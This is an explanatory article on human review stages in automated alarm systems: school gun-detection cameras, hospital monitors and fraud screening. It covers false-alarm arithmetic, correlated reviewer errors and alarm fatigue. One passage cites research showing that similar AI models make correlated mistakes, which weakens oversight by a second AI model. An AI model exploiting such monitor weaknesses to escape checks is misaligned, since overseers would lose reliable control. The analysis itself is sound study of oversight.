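# Human review in automated alarm systems: how well it catches errors and whether it lasts

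## What does a human reviewer do in an automated alarm system?

An automated alarm system monitors a stream of data for one kind of event and raises an alert when it may have found one. Examples include cameras that look for guns, hospital bedside monitors and software that checks card payments for fraud. In many systems, a review stage follows, in which a person looks at the evidence and either confirms or cancels the alert. In these systems, only a confirmed alert leads to a response, such as sending police, treating the patient or stopping the payment. Vendors often describe this arrangement as having a "human in the loop".

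Gun detection in schools is easy to follow from start to finish because it has few steps and the companies that sell it have described them. Its use is also spreading. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that four of the state's 24 school systems were using cameras with gun-detection software and six were considering it. The center argues that a person has to verify every alert because no detector on the market is right every time.

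### One alert, from the camera to the police

The software runs on the school's existing security cameras. In the system sold by ZeroEyes, one of the larger vendors, motion detection picks out ten frames per second and another program checks each one for a gun, according to Technical.ly. The gun has to be in plain sight, not in a bag or holster, and large enough in the picture. ZeroEyes's rule of thumb is 0.1 percent of the frame's pixels in adequate light, or about 45 by 45 pixels on an ordinary high-definition camera.

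*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how alerts reach a reviewer at Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software monitors cameras in schools, hospitals and businesses. When an object looks enough like a gun, the software gives it a score that estimates how likely it is to be one. If the score is at or above a preset threshold, the software sends an alert to a reviewer. No one is told about images that score lower.

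The reviewer gets still images and a short video clip, usually with a box drawn around the suspicious object. The video matters because a phone or an umbrella can look like a pistol in a single frame, and the seconds before and after may show what it is. ZeroEyes' analysts also pull up any other available camera angles. According to a ZeroEyes (2026) brochure on its operations centre, they check whether the object is a real firearm, what the person holding it is doing, and who else is nearby. If the reviewer cancels the alert, it is only logged, and the vendor may use the log entry to improve the software. If the reviewer confirms it, the centre calls 911 and notifies on-site security staff at the same time, giving the camera's location and a description of the person and the weapon. Some systems can also lock doors and sound alarms at this point.

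Vendors advertise best-case times of a few seconds for all this. ZeroEyes claims three to five seconds, and Omnilert claims in a press release that the check can take as little as three seconds and setting off the response two more. Safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, took one to two minutes to cancel a false alarm at Kenwood High School in October 2025, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

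### Who the reviewer is

ZeroEyes employs its own reviewers, veterans of the military or the police, who work in shifts around the clock. Their screens stay blank until the software flags something, rather than showing live video, according to a company statement in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. VOLT AI, a Maryland firm whose software also looks for fights and medical emergencies, trains reviewers in several parts of the world to cover all hours. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) reports that they watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment. Vendors' reviewers get a lot of practice at telling guns from other things because they handle alerts from many sites. Their main weakness is that they don't know the sites themselves.

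Local knowledge can determine whether a reviewer judges an alert correctly. Omnilert lists things that on-site staff would recognise at once: a starter pistol at track practice, a cadet drill, a play rehearsal, a familiar school police officer. The school district in Robinson, Texas, which uses VOLT, has had similar alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard's rifle. A remote reviewer can correctly identify a rifle in a teenager's hands, but only someone who knows what is happening at the school that afternoon can tell that it is harmless.

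The customer's own staff may review alerts instead of the vendor's. The Maryland Center for School Safety found that a school system's safety and security office typically does this, with several people receiving each alert in case one is busy. These reviewers may be in a central office and see no more of the scene than a vendor's analyst would, but they know the schools and can phone someone in the building. Vendor and customer staff can also review the same alert in turn. In Baltimore County, by Matthews' account, Omnilert's monitoring staff look first and school officials then decide whether the police are needed. The district's own description starts with its safety office and does not mention Omnilert's staff.

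An emergency dispatcher normally receives an alert after someone else has reviewed it. ZeroEyes sends 911 centres alerts that its analysts have already confirmed, so the dispatcher's task is to pass on the location and description. A dispatcher who receives an unchecked alert has a harder job, because they are the last person who could cancel it and probably the one who knows least about the school.

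### Why most alerts are false

A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no gun. A miss is a real gun that leads to no response, either because the machine fails to flag it or because a reviewer wrongly cancels the alert. Precision is the share of alerts triggered by a real gun. The base rate is how often the real event occurs among everything the machine examines, and it is extremely low for guns in school corridors.

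When the base rate is low, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a school district's software examines a million short clips a month, ten of which show a gun. The software flags nine of those ten, but it also wrongly flags one in every thousand clips without a gun. It classifies about 99.9 percent of clips correctly, yet each month the district gets about 1,000 false alarms and nine real alerts. Precision is 9 in 1,009, or 0.9 percent. Before a reviewer opens a flagged clip, the odds are more than 100 to 1 that there is no gun in it.

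The general rule is short. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of real events that the machine flags, and *f* for the share of harmless clips that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the false alarms in the second half of the denominator far outnumber the real ones unless *f* is about as tiny. For half the alerts in the invented district to be real, the software would have to flag only about one harmless clip in 111,000, instead of one in 1,000. Precision also depends on how common guns are where the software is used. The same software would have a precision of 90 percent in a place where one clip in a hundred shows a gun. A buyer who doesn't know how rare the event is can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figure about how many false alarms to expect.

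ZeroEyes processes more than three billion images a day, according to a promotional text from Intel. In late 2026, a ZeroEyes executive said the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts that year, of which more than 160 led to police apprehensions, according to KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*. If the daily volume held all year, those 4,000 alerts came from roughly a trillion images. In Baltimore County, staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police, according to a state inspector general's report that The Baltimore Banner summarised.

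That last figure is close to precision but differs from it. Some of the Baltimore County alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look, and an alert for a police officer's drawn pistol would be correct but require no response. Definitions of a "false positive" also vary. Omnilert notes that where the vendor handles everything, the term usually means an alert that a reviewer wrongly confirmed, which excludes the false alarms that reviewers cancelled. What counts as a gun can also vary. ZeroEyes claims more than 1,000 dispatches for "actual weapons", while its spokesperson told Undark that the company had identified more than 1,000 guns, "fake and real". A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless readers know whether it was measured before or after review and what counted as a gun.

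The threshold is the main control the operator has over all this. Raising it means that the software flags only the objects it scores most highly, which cuts false alarms but also drops the real guns that are blurred, distant or half hidden. Lowering it does the reverse. In the invented district the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Guns flagged, of 10 | Guns missed | False alarms a month | Precision |
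|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 7 | 3 | 100 | 6.5% |

Every row of the table includes errors. A better detector would improve every row, but somebody would still have to choose a threshold. Both vendors favor a low one. ZeroEyes says it puts detection ahead of reducing false alarms because its analysts filter the false alarms out. Omnilert builds its system to flag anything that resembles a gun, because missing a real one would be so serious. The machine therefore raises so many false alarms partly because a person reviews them. At the middle setting, a district with no reviewers would send police to its schools for about 1,000 false alarms a month, and it would soon have to raise the threshold and accept more misses.

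### What review cannot do

A reviewer sees only what the machine flags, so review can remove false alarms but cannot recover an event that the machine missed. A careless reviewer also dismisses some real events. In gun detection, the share of real guns that lead to a response is the share that the machine flags multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer confirms. If the machine flags 90 percent of guns and the reviewer confirms 95 percent of those, about 86 percent lead to a response. Even a perfect reviewer could raise that only to 90 percent.

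The shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shows this limit. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student walked into the cafeteria and fired ten shots within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded others and then killed himself. The school was running Omnilert's software, which raised no alert for his gun.

The company and the school district give slightly different reasons why the software did not flag the gun. In a statement printed in full in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert said that nothing had malfunctioned. It wrote that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that pointed at another part of the room. The company understood that the gunman had kept the weapon hidden until he reached the cafeteria. According to WPLN News, the district said he was too far from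 the cameras. An email quoted by ABC17 News refers only to his "position and location relative to our cameras". The difference matters for blame, because the software missed the gun if it was in the picture but too small to flag, whereas a gun outside the picture is a gap in camera coverage. A student whom the gunman wounded sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the company had not adequately disclosed such limits, and no court has ruled on the claim.

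Under either account, the system raised no alert, so reviewers had no clip to check and their skill could not have helped. The same cafeteria camera did flag guns later that day, when police officers came in with theirs drawn. Omnilert offers this as proof that the system worked. It is decent evidence that the software could recognise a gun in front of that camera, but not that it could detect one elsewhere in the room.

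The Maryland Center for School Safety found that school systems typically put the software on only some of a school's cameras, because the licence fee depends on how many are covered. After the shooting, Nashville put the software on more cameras and added a second detection system, made by Evolv, in its middle and high schools. Both steps give the automated systems more chances to flag a weapon, which is the only way to reduce this kind of miss, since more or better reviewers would not have helped.

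### Other alarms with a review stage

Fields with little else in common use the same sequence of alert, review and response. Indoor gunshot sensors detect the sound of a shot and the infrared flash from the muzzle, and after an alert somebody has to check the nearby cameras or go and look. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. Companies that run chatbots use software to flag conversations that may point to violence or self-harm.

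| Alarm | What the machine flags | Who usually reviews | Response to a confirmed alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshot sensors | A sound or flash like gunfire | School or security staff | Sending police, locking down the building |
| Hospital heart monitoring | A dangerous or irregular rhythm | A nurse, or a technician at a bank of screens | Treating the patient |
| Bank transaction screening | A payment that resembles fraud or money laundering | A bank's analyst | Stopping the payment, reporting it |
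| Security operations centres | Activity that resembles an intrusion | A security analyst | Cutting off a computer or an account |
| Chatbot safety flags | A conversation that suggests danger | The AI company's staff | Suspending the account, contacting the authorities |

Reviewers in these jobs differ in what they can find out. A nurse can walk to the bed and look at the patient, whereas a bank analyst has a record of past payments and perhaps a telephone number. But they all review cases flagged by a machine, and when the event is rare, most of the alarms are false.

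A review stage's protection depends on how many of the machine's errors the reviewer catches and whether the review lasts. The reviewer has to keep catching errors hour after hour, even when nearly every alert is false or the machine is nearly always right. Reviewers also cost money every day, and an organisation may eventually remove them, give them less time for each alert, or formally keep the review after it has stopped changing anything.

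## How many errors can a second check remove?

The arithmetic for a machine followed by a reviewer is the same as for two medical tests in a row, where the doctor orders the second test only for patients who test positive on the first.

### Two tests in a row

Suppose the machine raises *F* false alarms and *R* real alerts. The reviewer cancels a share *r* of the false alarms (the rejection rate) and confirms a share *s* of the real alerts. Then

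false alarms that pass = *F*(1 − *r*)

real alerts that pass = *Rs*

precision after review = *Rs* / (*Rs* + *F*(1 − *r*))

If 10 of 1,000 alerts are real, and a reviewer cancels 95 percent of the false alarms and confirms 95 percent of the real alerts, then on average about 50 of the 990 false alarms pass, along with 9.5 of the 10 real alerts. Precision rises from 1 percent to about 16 percent, a large improvement, but the police still go out to about five false alarms for every real gun.

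Before review, the odds that an alert is real are 1 to 99. Review multiplies those odds by *s*/(1 − *r*), where *s* is the share of real alerts the reviewer confirms and *r* is the share of false alerts the reviewer cancels. Here both are 0.95, so the multiplier is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the odds that a confirmed alert is real are 19 to 99, or roughly 1 to 5. For half of the confirmed alerts to be real, the multiplier would have to be 99, so a reviewer who confirms 95 percent of real alerts would have to cancel just over 99 percent of false ones.

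This reviewer prevents about 940 false responses per 1,000 alerts but wrongly cancels one real alert in every 2,000 alerts. Any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes will cancel some real alerts.

How worthwhile a second check is depends on the base rate. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated two-step testing for Covid-19, with a rapid test that finds 70 percent of infections and a slower laboratory test that finds 90 percent. They started with 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected. The rapid test alone found 14,000 infections and wrongly flagged 2,400 healthy people. Rechecking every positive in the laboratory cut the false positives to 48, but it also cut the infections found to 12,600. A hospital might well refuse to miss 1,400 infections that the rapid test had found in exchange for fewer false positives.

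If only 50 of the 100,000 are infected, confirmation removes far more errors for each real case it loses. By the same formulas, the rapid test finds 35 infections and wrongly flags about 3,000 people. Confirmation removes all but about 60 of those errors and loses three or four real cases. Alarms for rare events resemble this second case, so even a fallible reviewer can be worth having.

Pokharel and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, in which the laboratory rechecked the negatives, and it found 19,400 of the 20,000 infections. In a school, this would mean having a person watch all the video that the software did not flag, but the school bought the software to do that job.

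### Look-alikes

The 16 percent figure is based on the assumption that every false alarm is equally easy for the reviewer to cancel, but some are much harder. A look-alike is a false alarm that misleads the reviewer for the same reason it misled the machine, as a chip bag held like a pistol can.

If 10 percent of the false alarms are look-alikes, the reviewer might cancel only 40 percent of those. With everything else unchanged, about 59 of the 99 look-alikes would pass review, along with about 45 of the other 891 false alarms. That makes about 104 false alarms that pass, twice as many as before, and precision drops to about 8 percent.

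The obvious remedy is a second reviewer, who has to agree before anyone calls the police. If that reviewer has the same weakness, the remedy disappoints:

| Reviewers who must all confirm | Real alerts that pass | False alarms that pass, no look-alikes | False alarms that pass, 10% look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 990 |
| One | 9.5 | 50 | 104 |
| Two | 9.0 | 2.5 | 38 |
| Three | 8.6 | 0.1 | 21 |

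The first reviewer removes the easy false alarms, so more than half of those that reach the second reviewer are look-alikes. After the second review, 94 percent of the remaining false alarms are look-alikes. Each additional reviewer then removes only about 40 percent of the remaining false alarms and still cancels 5 percent of the remaining real alerts.

An organisation that measured only averages would not see this coming. It would find that its first reviewer cancels 89.5 percent of false alarms, assume that the second would do equally well on what was left, and expect about 11 to pass instead of 38. The correct formula has one more term:

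share of false alarms that pass both = *f*₁*f*₂ + covariance

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares that each reviewer would pass alone, and the covariance measures how much the two reviewers tend to fail on the same items. In the example, the first term accounts for 11 false alarms and the covariance for the other 27.

The invented reviewers' errors have a correlation of about 0.29, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Errors in real checks can be more strongly correlated. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined patients in Oxford who had taken the same bowel cancer test twice. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of them would have tested positive again. Instead, 63 did, a correlation of 0.48. The repeat test therefore removed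 about half of the false positives, compared with the more than 90 percent expected if errors were independent. The test detects traces of blood, and a likely explanation is that some of these people were bleeding for reasons other than cancer, which a second sample would also pick up.

The machine can also present its first reviewer with look-alikes, because it selects what the reviewer sees. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested this with software that Australian passport staff use to catch people applying under a false name. The software searches more than a million passport photos and shows the reviewer the eight that most resemble the applicant, so the wrong faces are look-alikes. Students had to decide whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, which one. They were wrong on 55 percent of trials with adult faces.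 Passport officers who did this work in their jobs were no more accurate. Seven specialist examiners with far more training were more accurate than both groups by 20 percentage points.

Some of that difficulty was unrelated to the software's choices, because the adult photos were taken almost ten years apart on average and picking one face from eight is harder than confirming or cancelling a single alert. Still, the experiment is a good reason to distrust rejection rates measured on ordinary pictures. A reviewer who can nearly always tell a phone from a pistol may do much worse on phones that a gun detector has mistaken for guns.

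The alert itself can mislead the reviewer. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants compared pairs of faces with labels that supposedly showed the verdict. They were generally less accurate when the label was wrong than when it gave no verdict. The box that gun-detection software draws around a suspicious object might have a similar effect, and a second reviewer would see the same box.

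### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

A person is a more independent check on a machine than another machine would be. *Can You Trust What You See* (2026) compared people and four AI models at spotting synthetic images of legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in which images they got right was 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the mistakes of different language models have become more alike as the models have improved. A company that replaced its reviewer with a second AI model might therefore lose more protection than the model's accuracy would suggest.

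A correlation of 0.3 is still well above zero, and some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes audits of error overlap between clinicians and AI, cites a finding from breast screening that the lesions radiologists struggle to diagnose are also difficult for AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that software teams also made correlated mistakes, even though they worked independently, and a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which such correlation comes from inputs that are hard for everyone.

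Even when people and machines make different errors, it is hard to use that difference to reduce errors overall. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that AI models had also done. They found considerable room for people and AI to correct each other. But people given AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even in cases where their overall accuracy rose. On average, the methods they tried for combining human and AI judgements improved little on whichever of the two was better alone.

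None of these studies measured a working alarm system, so they can't supply the look-alike share for gun detection or bank fraud. Buyers will rarely find it elsewhere. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require measuring whether the clinician and the model fail on the same cases.

### The reviewer's own threshold

A reviewer can cancel more false alarms by getting better at telling guns from other objects, or by requiring stronger evidence before confirming an alarm. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two changes.

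The theory assumes that each image gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression of a gun. Impressions vary even between images of the same kind, so there are two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless objects and one, further up the scale, for guns. The reviewer confirms the alert if the impression is above some personal threshold. The hit rate is the share of guns above the threshold, which is *s* in the formulas above. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects above it, or 1 − *r*. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d-prime and measures how well the reviewer can tell the two apart:

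*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.95) is 1.64 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64. The reviewer in the example therefore has a d-prime of about 3.3. For comparison, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes two alarm systems built for a task in which half of the products were faulty. The system with a d-prime of 2.6 was right in 90 percent of its alarms, and the system with a d-prime of 1.05 in 70 percent.

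Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error and leaves d-prime alone. With no look-alikes, the same reviewer could produce any of these results:

| Reviewer's threshold | Real alerts confirmed, of 10 | False alarms confirmed, of 990 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9.9 | 166 | 6% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| Strict | 8.5 | 12 | 41% |

Which row is best depends on how rare real alerts are and how much each error costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule. The reviewer should confirm when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a gun as from a harmless object, where

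β = (odds against a real alert) × (cost of a false response ÷ cost of a wrongly cancelled real alert)

The middle threshold corresponds to β = 1. With odds of 99 to 1 against a real gun, it is right only if cancelling an alert about a real gun is 99 times as bad as sending the police for nothing. If missing a gun is worse than that, the reviewer should be more lenient, even though this means more false responses. Real reviewers may not adjust their thresholds this closely. Meyer and Kuchar cite many experiments in which people moved their thresholds too little when the odds or the consequences of errors changed, which psychologists call "sluggish beta".

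A stricter threshold removes more look-alikes, but it also rejects more real guns. The reviewer in the example confirms 60 percent of look-alikes and 95 percent of guns, which corresponds to a d-prime of 1.4. To reject 95 percent of look-alikes, the same reviewer would have to be so strict that they confirmed only 40 percent of guns. Better evidence or training could help the reviewer distinguish guns from look-alikes, but an instruction to be more careful only moves the threshold.

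### Setting the machine for the pair

The machine has a threshold too, and its best setting depends on the reviewer. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, worked this out for factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts an operator, who checks the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. They modelled the machine and the operator as two detectors watching "partially correlated noisy channels", meaning that both get imperfect information about the same process and share some of the imperfections.

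Designers usually set the machine's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting isn't the best one for the machine and operator together. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the operator's way of monitoring. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommended setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind, which they expected to bring large gains.

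In the invented school district described earlier, the low threshold gave ten guns and 10,000 false alarms a month, and the middle one gave nine guns and 1,000 false alarms. If the reviewer is right 95 percent of the time at either threshold, the low one finds more guns, 9.5 against about 8.6, but leads to 500 false responses instead of 50. If ten times as many alerts leave less time for each, however, the reviewer might confirm only 80 percent of real alerts and cancel only 90 percent of false ones. The low threshold would then lead to responses for eight guns and 1,000 false alarms, which is worse than the middle threshold on both counts.

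The low threshold that ZeroEyes and Omnilert favour works as long as the extra alerts don't make the reviewers perform worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) draw a stronger conclusion from Sorkin and Woods, that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. In their own experiments, however, student pilots were more accurate with an alert that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of each, which supports the vendors' preference. But more than half of the aircraft in the test were on a conflicting course, so the result is weak evidence about alerts that are 99 percent false.

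For a school, the realistic alternative to human review is the machine alone with a higher threshold, since nobody could watch every camera. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations might suggest that the machine alone would do almost as well as the machine and a person together. They found that an alarm and a person who each have a d-prime of 1 can reach at most about 1.3 together, even if their errors are independent and the person weighs the alarm perfectly. If the alarm's d-prime is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair reaches only 2.06.

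When the event is rare, though, a small gain in d-prime can remove many false alarms. At the middle threshold, the district's software has a d-prime of about 4.4, and the 95 percent reviewer passes 50 false alarms and about 8.6 guns. Without a reviewer, the district could raise the software's threshold until it flagged the same number of guns, but it would still get about 460 false alarms if the bell-curve assumption is correct. With the look-alikes added, about 105 false alarms pass review, which is still far fewer than 460.

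With a poor reviewer, the system does worse than the software alone. Someone with a d-prime of 1 and a middle threshold would confirm 69 percent of the real alerts and 31 percent of the false ones, leaving about six guns and 310 false alarms. The software alone, with its threshold set to flag as many guns, would raise only about 24 false alarms. Meyer and Kuchar warn that adding a person to a highly sensitive system can make it worse, especially if the person trusts it too little. Whether a review stage helps therefore depends on how well the reviewer can tell real alerts from false ones, so no general rule in favour of keeping a human in the loop can settle it.

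### Why different evidence helps

After the first review in the look-alike example, 104 false alarms remain. A second person viewing the same clip cuts them to 38. The second check could instead be a telephone call to the school, where somebody can look at the student directly. If the person who answers can recognise a chip bag as easily as any other harmless object, and so cancels 95 percent of the remaining false alarms, about five are left. Precision is then 63 percent, compared with 19 percent when two people view the same clip.

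The call doesn't have to be very reliable to cancel as many false alarms as the second viewer. It would need to cancel about 64 percent of those remaining, and if it cancelled 80 percent, 21 would pass. It would lose no more real alerts than the second viewer, provided the person who answers confirms the same 95 percent of them.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers often assume medical tests are independent because it simplifies the mathematics, and that this assumption is more plausible when two tests measure different aspects of a disease, such as fever and loss of taste in some viral infections. On a hospital ward, a second technician watching the same heart trace sees the same misleading spikes, but a nurse at the bedside can see that the patient is brushing his teeth. Similarly, a bank analyst learns more by telephoning the customer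 than by rereading the payment record.

In gun detection, another camera angle can help because an object that has the outline of a pistol from the front may look nothing like one from the side. But if the second camera hangs next to the first, or the object is just as small and blurred in its picture, the two images will probably mislead the reviewer in the same way. Calling the site also adds local knowledge that a remote reviewer lacks.

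The person who answers the call may be in an office with no view of the student, or may accept the caller's suspicion without checking it. Calling also takes time, which matters if the gun is real. The operator has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. If an unanswered call cancels the alert, the system will miss real guns whenever the office is empty or the staff are already hiding. Treating an unanswered call as confirmation will send police to every look-alike that the first reviewer let through while the office was empty.

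## What happens to reviewers when most alarms are false?

In the calculations above, each reviewer's skill stayed constant throughout the shift. But people's behavior changes with what they see, and a reviewer who has just cancelled a hundred alerts in a row may check the next one differently.

Hospital researchers use the term "alarm fatigue" when staff react more slowly, more weakly or not at all after many alarms that needed no action. The press drew attention to the problem in 2010, after a patient died at an American hospital. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, report that the monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but no one working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

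The term covers at least three mechanisms, and each makes a different prediction about a reviewer:

| Mechanism | What makes it worse | What the reviewer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect (loss of trust in the alarm) | A larger share of false alerts | React slowly or cancel without much checking, even when alerts are few |
| Overload | More alerts per hour, whether real or false | Spend less time on each alert, or leave some unchecked |
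| Rare-target effect | Fewer real events among the items checked | Wrongly cancel real events, even with plenty of time |

The difference between these mechanisms matters because a fix for one may not fix the other. Hiring a second reviewer to share the alerts halves the load on the first, but only the same tiny proportion of each reviewer's alerts is real. The mechanisms tend to occur together, because a detector with a low threshold produces many alerts and most of them are false. Their effects are therefore hard to separate in studies of working hospitals, and the clearest evidence for each comes from the laboratory.

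### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock and then called it off. When he warned them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. He measured fear, though, and people can act on a warning without being afraid.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often volunteers responded to alarms while working on another task. The share of alarms that were real varied. About nine in ten volunteers matched their response rate to that share, so if a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter of all the alarms.

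Matching is a poor strategy. If one alarm in four is real and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person who ignores every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while one who responds to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time. If missing a real alarm is much worse than responding to a false one, the best strategy is to respond to all of them. In the invented school district, where 0.9 percent of alerts are real, someone who matched would respond to about one alert in 110 and so ignore nearly all the real ones.

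A gun-detection reviewer has more to go on than Bliss's volunteers did, because the clip shows what set off the alert. The experiment suggests what happens when a reviewer stops looking at the clip and judges alerts by the alarm's track record instead.

Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reduce reliance. The student pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe partly fit this pattern. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, they complied with it less but did better at their simultaneous flying task.

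A full-time reviewer has no other task to do, so false alarms bring no such benefit. Because the reviewer never sees what the software misses, he or she gets daily evidence that the software is oversensitive and almost none that it can miss things.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task a little like screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. They could take as long as they wanted, but they gave up sooner when tools were rare.

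Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that when targets are rare, viewers mostly set stricter thresholds and their d-prime changes little. If the reviewer in the earlier example became strict enough to miss 30 percent of real guns, only about three false alarms would pass instead of 50, and precision would rise from 16 percent to about 70 percent. A school district that counted only wasted police visits would conclude that its reviewer had improved, even though the reviewer was missing more guns.

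Meyer and Kuchar's rule justifies some of this shift. But with odds of 99 to 1 against a real gun, the strict threshold in this example is correct only if missing a gun is about two and a half times as bad as sending the police to a false alarm. Almost anyone running a school would consider a missed gun much worse than that.

The effect may be smaller in alert review. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of the misses were hasty key presses, and that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could take back an answer. Wolfe's group responded by testing harder images, and found that letting volunteers correct their answers did not restore performance. Gun-detection software also draws a box around the suspicious object, so the reviewer has no search to give up on. But the box helps only with searching. Papesh and Goldinger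 (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, had participants decide whether two photographs showed the same face, which requires no search. Participants still missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare.

Training doesn't seem to prevent these misses either. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms showing cancer into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of those cancers, compared with 12 percent when they read the same cases in a set where half the women had cancer.

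Reviewers see only what the machine flags, so the rarity that matters for them is the share of alarms that are real (the machine's precision), not the base rate. In the invented district, guns are about 900 times as common among the alarms as in everything the software scans, but they are still about as rare as the tools in Wolfe's hardest condition.

### Nurses and bedside monitors

Drew and colleagues counted every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million, most of them silent messages on a screen. About 380,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. According to the review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, reacting to alarms takes up 35 percent of an intensive-care nurse's working time.

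Four nurses with doctorates judged 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8 percent were false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's channels, produced 45 percent of the alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the others were too. The false alarm rate ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, to 97 percent for one kind of slow rhythm.

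The nurses could classify all but 15 of the alarms, and in a test on 300 alarms, pairs of nurses agreed 95 percent of the time. People can therefore sort real alarms from false ones very well if they have time and all the recorded data. Staff on the unit had less time and less data. The monitors recorded seven electrical views of the heart but displayed only two. In one false alarm, six of the seven views showed what looked like a lethal rhythm, probably because the patient was moving an arm, and the one clean view was not on the screen. Even a well-rested nurse who fully trusted the monitor would probably have misread that alarm.

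Many correct alarms were no more useful than false ones. The monitors correctly flagged 168 runs of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* describes a Kenyan newborn unit where 87 percent of about 565,000 alarms ended within 30 seconds. A nurse who waits briefly before responding may have learned, correctly, that most alarms end without help.

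In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues studied whether useless alarms slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm non-actionable if it neither led to treatment or a consultation nor should have. By that measure, 87 percent of alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward were non-actionable, although three-quarters of the intensive-care alarms were based on correct measurements. The researchers timed how long a nurse outside the room took to enter or look through the window after a potentially critical alarm.

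| Useless alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

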